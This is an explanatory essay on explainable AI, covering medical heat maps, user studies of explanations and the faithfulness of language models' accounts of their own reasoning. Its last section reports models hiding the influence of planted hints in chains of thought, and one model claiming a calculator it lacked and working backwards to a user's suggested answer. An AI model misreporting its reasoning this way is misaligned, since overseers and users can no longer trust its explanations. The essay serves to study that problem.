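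Some clinics were already using heat maps for quality assurance. In Harvard Catalyst's version of the announcement, Rajpurkar says the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

This is a good reason not to use a heat map to locate disease. It is weaker evidence that the maps were unfaithful, because a radiologist's outline shows where the disease is, not what the program used. If a program relied on a metal marker in the corner of the image, a faithful heat map would fall completely outside the outline. Coarse maps also score badly even when they are in the right place, because a nodule one centimetre across fills only about 13% of a map cell 2.5 centimetres wide.

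Testing the maps against the program itself produces a different ranking. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* measured how the program's score rose as the researchers kept more of each chest X-ray, starting with the parts that a heat map ranked highest. A higher result means the map was better at ranking the influential parts first. A method called Guided Integrated Gradients reached 0.735, while Grad-CAM reached 0.594, below the 0.683 for a random selection of pixels.

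Grad-CAM therefore did worse than chance, although its maps had looked more focused to the researchers. They advise caution about the measure, which seems reasonable because a program that has only processed whole X-rays may respond strangely to an isolated patch, and random pixels from all over the image may preserve more of the chest's general appearance. But this leaves no agreed way to decide whether the researchers' impression or the score was wrong.

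### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detection

Heat maps have been more useful to developers, who can examine many of them and run experiments on the program. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported programs that detected COVID-19 accurately on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built similar programs to find out how such programs worked.

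The training data were of the same kind that the earlier groups had used. The 408 COVID-positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any systematic difference between the two collections also separated patients with COVID-19 from those without it. The programs did well on new images from these collections, but their performance fell by half on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

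The heat maps were sometimes red over the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the collections. The maps also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely use to assess COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested these clues by editing the images. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. The predicted odds also rose when the researchers moved the collarbones to the top edge of the image, which imitated a difference in how patients were positioned in the two collections.

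They also trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The network changed the whiteness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often added or removed side markers too. The original programs usually reversed their results for the altered images. Each pair of images is therefore a counterfactual explanation in pictures, though the reader still has to spot the differences and work out which mattered.

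The maps were helpful here because the red was in places where no lung disease could be. Red over a lung would have been much less informative, since it could mean disease, a drain or something else. Other shortcuts affect the whole image, so a heat map has no particular region to mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts for COVID-19 programs.

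DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use, whereas Ghassemi and colleagues advised against requiring it and trusted testing instead. DeGrave and colleagues' objection to relying on outside data alone is strong, because some shortcuts work in other hospitals too. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a program could do well in both by recognising men.

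The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Ghassemi is mainly concerned with individual patients. According to a study she co-authored, as described in a *Fortune* article quoted by MIT News, current methods can give a broad idea of how a system works but are unreliable for individual decisions. DeGrave and colleagues used the maps to get a broad idea and confirmed what the maps suggested with edited images, a check that a doctor with one patient's heat map usually can't make.

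### How doctors respond to marked regions

In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024, 220 US physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI program. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Of the physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine.

Some of the physicians saw local explanations, which were boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice. The others saw what the researchers called global explanations, a typical X-ray of the suggested condition beside the patient's, with a note that the program had found them similar. This is a loose use of "global", since the comparison still concerns one patient. Radiologists had prepared all the explanations by hand, so the experiment tested how physicians respond to carefully placed boxes. Real heat maps may be much less tidy.

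| Advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes clearly helped when the program's advice was right. When it was wrong, roughly three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either kind of explanation, and the small difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Which explanation did better also varied by case. When the program suggested pneumonia on a normal X-ray, 6 of 28 physicians given a box made the correct diagnosis, compared with 11 of 28 given a typical X-ray as the explanation. When it mistook a broken rib for a nodule, 6 of 27 were correct with a box and 2 of 31 with a typical X-ray.

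Physicians who saw boxes spent nearly four seconds less on the advice and tended to agree with it more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers describe this as reliance without verification. It could lead to overreliance (accepting a system's output when it is wrong), though the accuracy figures don't show that boxes made this worse. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

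The physicians did not rate the advice with boxes as significantly more useful, and they were no more confident in their diagnoses. A survey of their opinions would therefore have missed the effect. Paul Yi, one of the researchers, warned in RSNA's press release against relying too heavily on the computer, because AI is not always right. Explanations in words may affect doctors differently from marked regions. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared the two in another trial.

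### Newer image models

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and calculate how much each patch should influence the others. Developers often display these attention weights as a heat map. The lung scan model that highlighted nodules was a vision transformer, and its heat map still showed where attention was high but not what the model detected there.

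*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the 2018 weight test to HiT, a transformer that classifies images. Randomizing the weights changed the maps greatly, and the researchers concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test supports the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on what the model has learned.

The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* still lists unstable results, inconsistent methods, limited fidelity to the model and too little clinical validation among the weaknesses of current explanations. It warns that many methods may add uncertainty instead of clarifying how the model works. The standards for judging heat maps are not settled either. *Saliency-Bench*, a collection of tests for visual explanations, describes a good map as one that highlights the regions that influenced the model and aligns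 the model's rationale with human reasoning. Those aims conflict whenever the model has used a side marker, because a faithful map would highlight the marker, which a radiologist would not treat as a sign of disease.

Other researchers try to change what the model learns. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* describes several such attempts on chest X-rays. One, GazeGNN, combines each image with a record of where a radiologist looked. This might make the model less likely to rely on a letter in the corner of the image, but it might still rely on chest drains, because radiologists look at those too.

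## How people read numbers, charts and sentences

People's opinion of an explanation can differ from its effect on them, as with the boxes in the *Radiology* experiment, so researchers have tried to measure both. They have also tested numbers, bar charts and sentences, mostly on students and paid online workers.

### Three robots that made the same moves

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, asked participants to imagine being trapped on another planet while three robots crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. (They had posted a first version, *The Who in Explainable AI*, in 2021.) All three robots made exactly the same moves and differed only in how they "thought out loud":

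- The first robot gave reasons for its moves in ordinary language.
- The second announced each move, for example "I will move right", and gave no reason.
- The third displayed its Q-values.

A Q-value is a program's learned estimate of how much reward an action in a given situation will eventually lead to. The program picks the action with the highest value, so if moving right has a Q-value of 5 and moving left has 3, the robot moves right. The numbers do not show why moving right is better, and the program does not store that information. Nobody told participants what the numbers were or which number belonged to which move.

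The first robot gave explicit explanations, the second spoke without explaining anything, and the third gave implicit explanations. The researchers included the second robot so they could compare speech that gave reasons with speech that didn't.

The robot with the numbers gave the most faithful explanations of the three, because its Q-values had determined its moves. The first robot's reasons came from a translation network designed to produce what a person might plausibly have said while making the same move, and nothing guaranteed that they matched the program's calculation.

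The participants were 96 students taking a university AI course and 83 workers with no knowledge of AI or programming from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They watched each robot succeed and fail, then ranked the three robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance after failing.

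Overall, the robot that gave reasons ranked highest and the one with the numbers ranked lowest. The odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times as great for the top robot as for the middle one, and 2.66 times as great for the middle one as for the bottom one.

The AI students preferred the first robot on all five measures. The other group clearly preferred it to the second robot only on friendliness, and did not find its explanations significantly more understandable than bare announcements. Some people in this group liked the announcements because they confirmed that the robot was doing what it said. Reasons may therefore matter less to people without technical knowledge than designers expect, at least when those people are only watching the robot.

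### Faith in numbers

The AI students found the second robot easier to understand than the third, but ranked the third as more intelligent. The same program had chosen every move, so neither robot could have been smarter. One student did not understand the third robot's method but could see that it was calculating something, and saw no sign of decision-making in the second. Another wrote that the maths had "an aura of intelligence".

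Several students also expected the numbers to help them find and repair faults. The numbers would have been of limited use, because they show which move the program rated highest but not how it came to rate the wrong move highest. The students had recently taken exams on the technique behind the robots, but only a few worked out what the numbers meant.

Some people without AI knowledge were impressed by output they could not understand. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Others associated numbers with precision and words with subjectivity.

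Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, but the evidence is stronger for the students. In the other group, the three robots' intelligence rankings did not differ significantly, and the robot that gave numbers ranked below the one that gave announcements on the other four measures. The conclusion about this group therefore rests largely on written comments from some of its members. Participants also could not give ties, so anyone who correctly thought the robots equally intelligent still had to put them in order.

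*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) uses this result as an example of harm the designer did not intend. The researchers had displayed the Q-values in good faith, but a dishonest company could add impressive numbers on purpose. Ehsan and Riedl suggest explanations that make people stop and think, such as asking what the robot would have done if the values had been different. They did not test whether such explanations reduce people's faith in numbers.

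Some of the first robot's advantage may come from its longer and more varied speech rather than its reasons. *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compared game-playing robots that explained their moves with robots that only announced them. Participants found the explaining robots more human-like, which did not surprise the researchers, since these robots communicated more. But participants did not rate the explaining robots as more competent or choose them more often as the likely winner. Among the robots that did not explain, participants liked a red one better than a blue one with a slightly lower voice. Such details could affect friendliness rankings in other studies too, including the lava experiment, where the three robots were blue, purple and green.

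### What an explanation leaves out

People misread the numbers in the robot study, which is unsurprising because the numbers had no labels. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested clearer explanations on 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning.

The explanations came from models that used measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether a person had a high risk of a chronic disease. Half of the participants saw explanations of a decision tree, and the others saw explanations of logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum. Both models are simple enough to inspect directly, so the researchers could make sure that every explanation was faithful. Any mistake came from the reading. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

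- The model architecture was the whole model, drawn as a tree or written as an equation with a table of weights.
- The decision surface was a chart showing how one person's result would change with two of the measurements while the others stayed the same.
- The counterfactual was a sentence, for example that the model would have predicted a low risk if the person's glucose had been 150 and their BMI 29.
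- The feature importance chart used bars to show how much the model relied on each measurement overall.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement true or false but not the second, so the correct answer to the second was always "cannot infer". For example, one statement about the bar chart was that a higher BMI and age would increase the predicted risk. The bars showed how much the model relied on these features, but not whether they raised or lowered the risk.

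| Explanation | Correct about what it conveyed | Correct about what it left out | Confidence of people who missed the gap, compared with those who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% | No significant difference |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% | Higher |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% | No significant difference |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% | Higher |

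(The percentages marked "about" follow from the paper's regression coefficients.)

For three of the four explanations, participants were right less than a third of the time on the statements that nobody could have settled, which is worse than guessing at random among the three answers. With the bar chart, about four in five drew a conclusion that the chart did not support.

People understood the decision surface and the bar chart best, but they also drew the most unsupported conclusions from them. The clearest comparison is between the decision surface and the counterfactual, because participants who saw the decision tree judged the same statement about both. The statement, that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors, was unanswerable because neither explanation ranked the factors. Participants realised this less often when they saw the decision surface.

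The pattern is not a simple trade-off, though, because participants scored about the same on what the model architecture and the counterfactual conveyed, but were significantly worse at noticing what the architecture left out. The two easy formats did significantly worse than the counterfactual on this second measure, but not significantly worse than the architecture. With only four formats, it is hard to tell whether ease itself or something else about these particular charts causes misreading.

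The test may also exaggerate how often people jump to conclusions. "Cannot infer" was correct for four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average. People who expect every quiz question to have a definite answer might avoid this option, even if they would be more careful with their own medical results. This would lower scores for all four formats, but it does not explain why some formats scored lower than others.

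The counterfactual result matters legally because the CJEU named counterfactuals as a possible way to explain an automated decision. One of the false statements was that lowering the BMI to 29 would have been enough on its own, although the counterfactual gave new values for both BMI and glucose and a note described this as the smallest possible change. Nearly half of the answers to such questions were wrong. Participants also thought the counterfactuals lacked detail. A company that sends a refused customer a correct counterfactual therefore cannot assume the customer will understand it.

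### Feeling sure about a model

Participants in this study rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Their average confidence was 72 for the statements they could settle and 67 for those they could not. Their accuracy fell much further, from about 64% to less than 30%.

When the explanation contained the answer, people who got it right were more confident than people who got it wrong, in all four formats. When it did not, confidence was a much less reliable sign of a correct response. People who drew unsupported conclusions from the bar chart or the model architecture were more confident than those who recognised they could not tell. Participants rated the bar chart and the decision surface as the easiest to understand. The ratings were accurate for the information these charts conveyed, but people also misread these two formats the most, which a designer who relied on the ratings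 would miss.

Psychologists had already found similar overconfidence about everyday objects. People think they understand how a bicycle works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who read Shapley values, which show each feature's average contribution to a result.

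Participants played private lenders on an invented website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with a predicted risk of default for each. Red cells showed features that raised the predicted risk, blue cells showed features that lowered it, and stronger colours meant larger contributions. Participants could call up new requests or make up their own to see the prediction. The model was a random forest of 100 decision trees, too many to follow by hand.

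The researchers recruited 40 people through a university mailing list and supervised them by video call. Another 107 people, recruited online, worked alone. Both groups rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after exploring the table, and again after writing down how the model worked, after taking a test, and after seeing their test results. The online group also gave a rating before seeing any explanations.

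| Average rating of own understanding | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring the coloured table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions, most of which asked which range the model's prediction would fall in. The supervised group answered 2.85 correctly on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. By the end, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the table. The online group's average rating was even lower at the end than before it saw any explanations.

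The supervised group's drop in ratings after the writing task is better evidence of an illusion than a drop after the test, because it came before anyone had seen a score. People would naturally lower their rating after learning that they had failed most of a test, whether or not they had been under an illusion. Nearly half of the supervised group lowered their rating after writing. Only a quarter of the online group did, and that drop was not significant, perhaps because these participants spent less time on the task.

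The colours in each row explained one prediction, but in the test participants had to predict the model's behaviour in new cases, so they looked for general rules. One looked for "global heuristics that always apply", and some called the model illogical when a case broke a rule they had formed. The colours also did not show how features interacted, which is what misled the customer in the loan example. However, every participant saw the explanations before the test, so we cannot tell from this study whether people would have done better or worse without them.

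### Explanations that people barely read

These studies more or less assume that people read the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues made the same assumption in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) until they looked at their data. They had asked online participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, supposedly so that struggling students could get help. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice.

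One group saw no explanations. The others saw how much each fact about the student had contributed to the suggestion, shown by highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a text. In the second round, which tested the bar chart and the text, one explanation contained a hidden instruction for participants to choose the wrong answer.

Of the participants who saw this explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction, although they had all passed an ordinary attention check. Across the whole experiment, participants spent less than five seconds on the suggestion and its explanation in 44.8% of cases.

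The 87% may overstate how inattentive people were. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everybody's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. In general, participants took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Some people may also have noticed the instruction but refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

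Reading quickly did not seem to make people's answers worse. Final choices made in under two seconds were correct 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on harder cases. With the AI's help, accuracy rose from 65.5% for first choices to 72.3% for final ones. The AI alone was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%), so people did no better than if they had always accepted its suggestion.

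An explanation meant to reveal errors or bias is worth reading in full even when the reader agrees with the AI system's answer. A reader who stops early could miss that both are wrong, or that the system reached the right answer for a bad reason, such as the hospital marker in the X-ray example.

### Persuasive, popular and useful formats

In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants changed their minds 42.9% of the time when the AI disagreed with their first choice. Compared with no explanation, a bar chart multiplied the odds of changing by about 4.9 and a text by about 6.5, while highlighting made no significant difference. All three formats gave the same kind of information, so the format itself may have influenced people.

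These figures are very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 2 to 22 for the text. The comparison also mixes two rounds of the experiment. The groups with highlighting or no explanation saw suggestions that the researchers had fixed in advance, with explanations worked out backwards from them. The bar chart and text groups saw the output of an actual model. This change could account for part of the difference.

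The texts were especially persuasive to people who had no experience with AI. They switched to the AI's suggestion in 76.7% of cases where it was right and they had been wrong, but also in 73.3% of cases where it was wrong and they had been right. The texts made them trust the AI more without helping them tell good advice from bad. For people with experience of AI, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. These subgroup differences were not tested statistically, so they are more a reason for further study than a firm result.

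*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for words. Thirty people, mainly university students, directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At every junction, an assistant suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a feature-importance map (the view of the road with the relevant parts highlighted) or a decision tree with the path to the suggestion marked. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The explanations for these contained a misleading feature, such as the weather, that participants had learned beforehand to look out for.

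Participants clearly preferred the sentences, followed by the maps and then the trees. They also accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with maps. But back-to-back mistakes made up a smaller share of all mistakes with trees than with sentences or maps.

Silva and colleagues suggest that a tree makes it easier to see what went wrong and correct one's idea of how the assistant works. People also spent longer on the trees, so they may have been more careful. The result does not show that trees led to the fewest mistakes overall. Trees would also be hard to recommend for a moving car if drivers need much longer to read them.

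The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand and deliberately made the errors recognisable. People may spot the word "weather" in a sentence more easily than the same clue in a highlighted picture. A real system that gives bad advice might still produce a sensible sentence, so the advantage of words in this experiment may not carry over to real systems.

People's preferences did not predict which format worked best for them. Participants who liked maps, for example, did not do best with maps, although a sample of 30 could easily miss a modest effect. In a second experiment with 60 people, the assistant chose a format for each person. People accepted more wrong advice when it considered only their preferences than when it also considered which formats had helped them avoid mistakes. But the assistant had to know the correct route to judge which formats had helped, and a real assistant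 with that knowledge would have no reason to give wrong directions.

### Paid participants, small tasks and self-ratings

People who earn a fixed amount for an online study have a reason to finish quickly, so they may read less carefully than people with something at stake. This is a serious objection to Spillner and colleagues' figures on reading time, but a weaker one to the findings on misunderstanding. In Chromik and colleagues' study, supervised participants spent more than twice as long exploring the loan table as the online group but answered only slightly more questions correctly, and they too overestimated their understanding.

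The tasks were also simpler than real decisions, and some involved no decision at all. The robot study collected rankings, so it shows that numbers impressed people but not that numbers would persuade anyone to follow a robot into danger. Asking people what a model would predict, or whether a statement follows from a chart, is also a substitute for testing real use. In 2020, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that results on such tasks did not predict results on actual decisions, as Spillner and colleagues note. Trials with professionals doing something close to their normal work, like the one with clinicians in *Fool Me Once?*, are therefore better evidence about harm.

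Buçinca's team also found that people's opinions of explanations did not predict how well they performed. Self-ratings are therefore weak evidence that an explanation works. They are appropriate in Chromik and colleagues' study because it compared what people thought they understood with what a test showed they understood.

Nobody in these studies had their own loan or diagnosis at stake. A refused customer has a strong reason to read the bank's letter closely, though Xuan and colleagues' results suggest that close reading may not be enough. A bank employee who checks AI suggestions all day and agrees with most of them may read no more carefully than the people in the graduation experiment.

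## What language models say about their own reasoning

Sentences that gave reasons were popular in several of these studies, and large language models can write such sentences about almost anything, including their own answers. (They can also write prose about another model's feature attributions, which is a different task.)

A language model can give its reasons before or after its answer. The text before the answer is called a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to write long ones, often thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). The text after the answer is usually a reply to a question such as "How did you get that?" Either text is an explicit explanation if it states how the model reached its answer, but that statement can be false.

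Neither is guaranteed to be faithful. MYCIN could display the rule it had just run, but a language model has no such rule to display, because it calculates each token by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through the layers of a neural network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model learns to explain by simulating the explanations in its training data, and learns to do the task through a different process. It could learn to add numbers in one way and explain addition in another.

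A chain of thought is more plausibly faithful than an explanation written after the answer, because the model uses it to produce the answer. But the model also uses the question, and the chain of thought may omit parts of the question that influenced the answer. The model may even have determined its answer before writing the first step.

### Testing chains of thought with hints

The best-known test of whether language models describe their own reasoning accurately uses only the models' inputs and outputs. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer.

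Suppose a model answers B to a question about enzymes, but answers C when the prompt also mentions that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. The hint is the only difference between the two prompts, so it probably caused the change. If the chain of thought contains only four sentences of biochemistry in favour of C and doesn't mention the professor, it omits the probable cause of the answer.

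The test counts only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer:

rate = (switches to the hinted answer that the chain attributes to the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

If 80 answers move to the hinted option and 20 of the chains acknowledge the hint, the rate is 20/80, or 25%.

Models sometimes change their answers by chance, and a model that reaches the hinted option this way has no influence to acknowledge. Chen's team corrected for this. Suppose that every question has four options and that, besides the 80 answers that moved to the hinted option, another 16 moved to an option that was neither the original answer nor the hinted one. There are two such options per question, so about 8 answers moved to each by chance. Probably about 8 of the 80 answers reached the hinted option by chance too. Removing them leaves 72, and the rate rises to 20/72, or 28%.

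*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to write more faithful chains of thought, asks open-ended questions so that a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by accident. It also uses only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and hints only at wrong answers.

In Chen's results, as summarized in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the models were not omitting it to save space.

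Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The newest dated from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the chain acknowledged each of the five text hints.

| Hint | Answers that moved to it | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
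| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorized access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth hint rearranged the options so that the target always came first. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the comparison.

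Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that put social pressure on them and most likely to acknowledge hints that involved breaking rules. Young suggests that training may have encouraged models to point out ethical violations, but did not test this.

In Young's study, the overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates are not comparable with Chen's lower figures. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen's study and 74.8% in Young's, where the hints were more explicit and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The company serving the model may also have updated it. Comparisons within Young's study are safer, and suggest that newer models in a family acknowledge hints more often than older ones and that size matters little.

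Even these comparisons depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the figures above, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain relied on the hint to reach its answer. Young also used a method that first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgment. It gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with 53.9% from the judge. A chain that notes the professor's opinion and then claims to reach C on biochemical grounds would match the phrase search but should fail the judge's test. That test is closer to measuring faithfulness, because a chain can mention a hint and still misstate its role.

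Young considers the ranking of the models stable across the two methods, but Qwen3.5-27B is first by one and seventh by the other.

People who read only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, since the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, and a letter alone contains no reasons. But a user who sees only that letter can't know about the hint.

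Low acknowledgment rates may exaggerate the problem, because a paper Young cites argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. The test also checks only for the influence that researchers planted, so a model that always acknowledges hints could still leave out other influences. Rates can also vary with the kind of hint. In another study Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

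### How a model added 36 and 59

The hint test can show that a chain of thought left something out, but not what the model did instead. Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They used an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between the prompt and one output token.

The graph consists of features, which here means patterns of activity inside the network and not properties of the input such as income. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one:

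1. Train a substitute for the network's neurons. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a large set of features to reproduce the neurons' combined output, with only a few features active at a time. The set for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.
2. Run the prompt and record which features are active. Whatever they fail to reproduce goes into the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.
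3. Calculate the arrows. The arrow from feature s to feature t is the activity of s multiplied by the weight of the connection:

   A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

4. Remove the features and arrows that contribute little to the output.
5. Label the remaining features by reading examples of text that activate them, and group those that seem to do the same job.

Suppose two features feed into a third. One has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5, so its arrow is 1.5. The other has an activity of 2 and a connection of −0.25, so its arrow is −0.5. The third feature receives a total of 1. These arrows are contributions that add up to a total, like the Shapley values for the refused loan, but they describe steps inside the model as well as the influence of the input.

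For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 led to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and from there to "the sum is near 92". The other worked out the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 led to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and from there to "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

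When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The researchers also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before.

The account is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. But according to the graph, the 9 in 95 came from an estimate of the whole sum, not from adding the tens and a carried 1. The explanation is plausible because it describes a correct way of adding these numbers, so a reader could check every step of the arithmetic without discovering that the model had used another method.

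The graph is an implicit explanation. It shows features and arrows, and the researchers decide that a feature means "the sum is near 92" and that a group of features forms a path. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announces a later method, acknowledges that tools such as attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". The researchers turned the graph into an explicit explanation when they wrote the sentence about two paths, much as a bank can turn a list of contributions into reasons.

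The researchers tested such readings by changing activity inside the original model. In one example, Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", and the graph showed an intermediate step for Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the step was real, because the change affected the original model's output and not just the substitute model's.

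However, the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. In a smaller model, the substitute built from the largest set of features predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of a set of test prompts. The error nodes correct the mismatch for any one prompt, but the substitute may still reach the same output in a different way.

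The graphs also don't explain the model's attention patterns, which determine what it draws on from earlier tokens. They take these patterns as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why.

Because of these gaps, the graph for 36 + 59 is stronger evidence that the two paths exist than that the model did no carrying anywhere. A carrying step could be hidden in an error node or in the attention patterns.

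### Steps the model needs

Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 after answering 95, so the description played no part in the answer. A defender of chains of thought can reply that this is the least favourable case. If a problem is too long for a model to solve internally, the model must write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text becomes part of the calculation. The hint test is also an unfavourable case, because a model with a hint can choose a letter without working anything out.

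Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written steps by changing those steps. Suppose a model writes out a long multiplication and somebody changes one of the partial products from 180 to 190. If the final answer rises by 10, it depended on that line. If the answer stays the same, it may not have depended on the line, or the model may have corrected the mistake. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of reasoning short, added mistakes to them and paraphrased them. According to Young's summary, how much the answers depended on the chains varied substantially from task to task.

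Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's chains of thought on calculations it could do and calculations it could not. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it working out the square root of 64, as its chain of thought implied. It still got 8 when the user suggested a different final answer.

The other calculation needed the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly. In one version, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In another, the user said they had worked out the whole problem by hand and got 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5 next, so it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and gave the cosine as 0.8 (the true value, in radians, is about 0.76). When the researchers suggested a different final answer, its chain of thought changed to reach that one.

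The reply about necessary steps therefore holds only if the model can carry out the steps it writes. In the cosine problem, the model could not carry out a required step and wrote a number that suited the user instead. Its chain of thought presented a borrowed answer as the result of a calculation, which is the behavior the hint test measures without looking inside the model.

Even when a written reasoning step is correct and necessary, it doesn't explain how the model computed it. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15" before its answer, the text gives an intermediate result but doesn't describe the activations that produced the 15.

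### Describing activations in words

Since at least 2024, researchers have also trained language models to describe activations directly, which would save people the work of labelling a graph. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), for example, trained a copy of a model to answer questions about the original model's activations. The activations replaced some of the words in the copy's prompt, and the rest of the prompt was a question, such as whether the text the original model had read was positive. The copy learned from about a million examples with known answers.

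They tested the oracle on 20 models that other researchers had trained to help users guess a secret word without ever saying it. The word was not in the text, so the oracle could not have copied it from the conversation. It named the right word only 21% of the time, but that was a large improvement on the 4% achieved by the best earlier tool that looked inside the model.

A wrong answer may look the same as a right one. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) notes that language models usually write with too much confidence unless they are trained not to, and reports the same problem in activation oracles. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), an oracle can also have a blind spot, where a concept is present in the activations but the oracle doesn't mention it.

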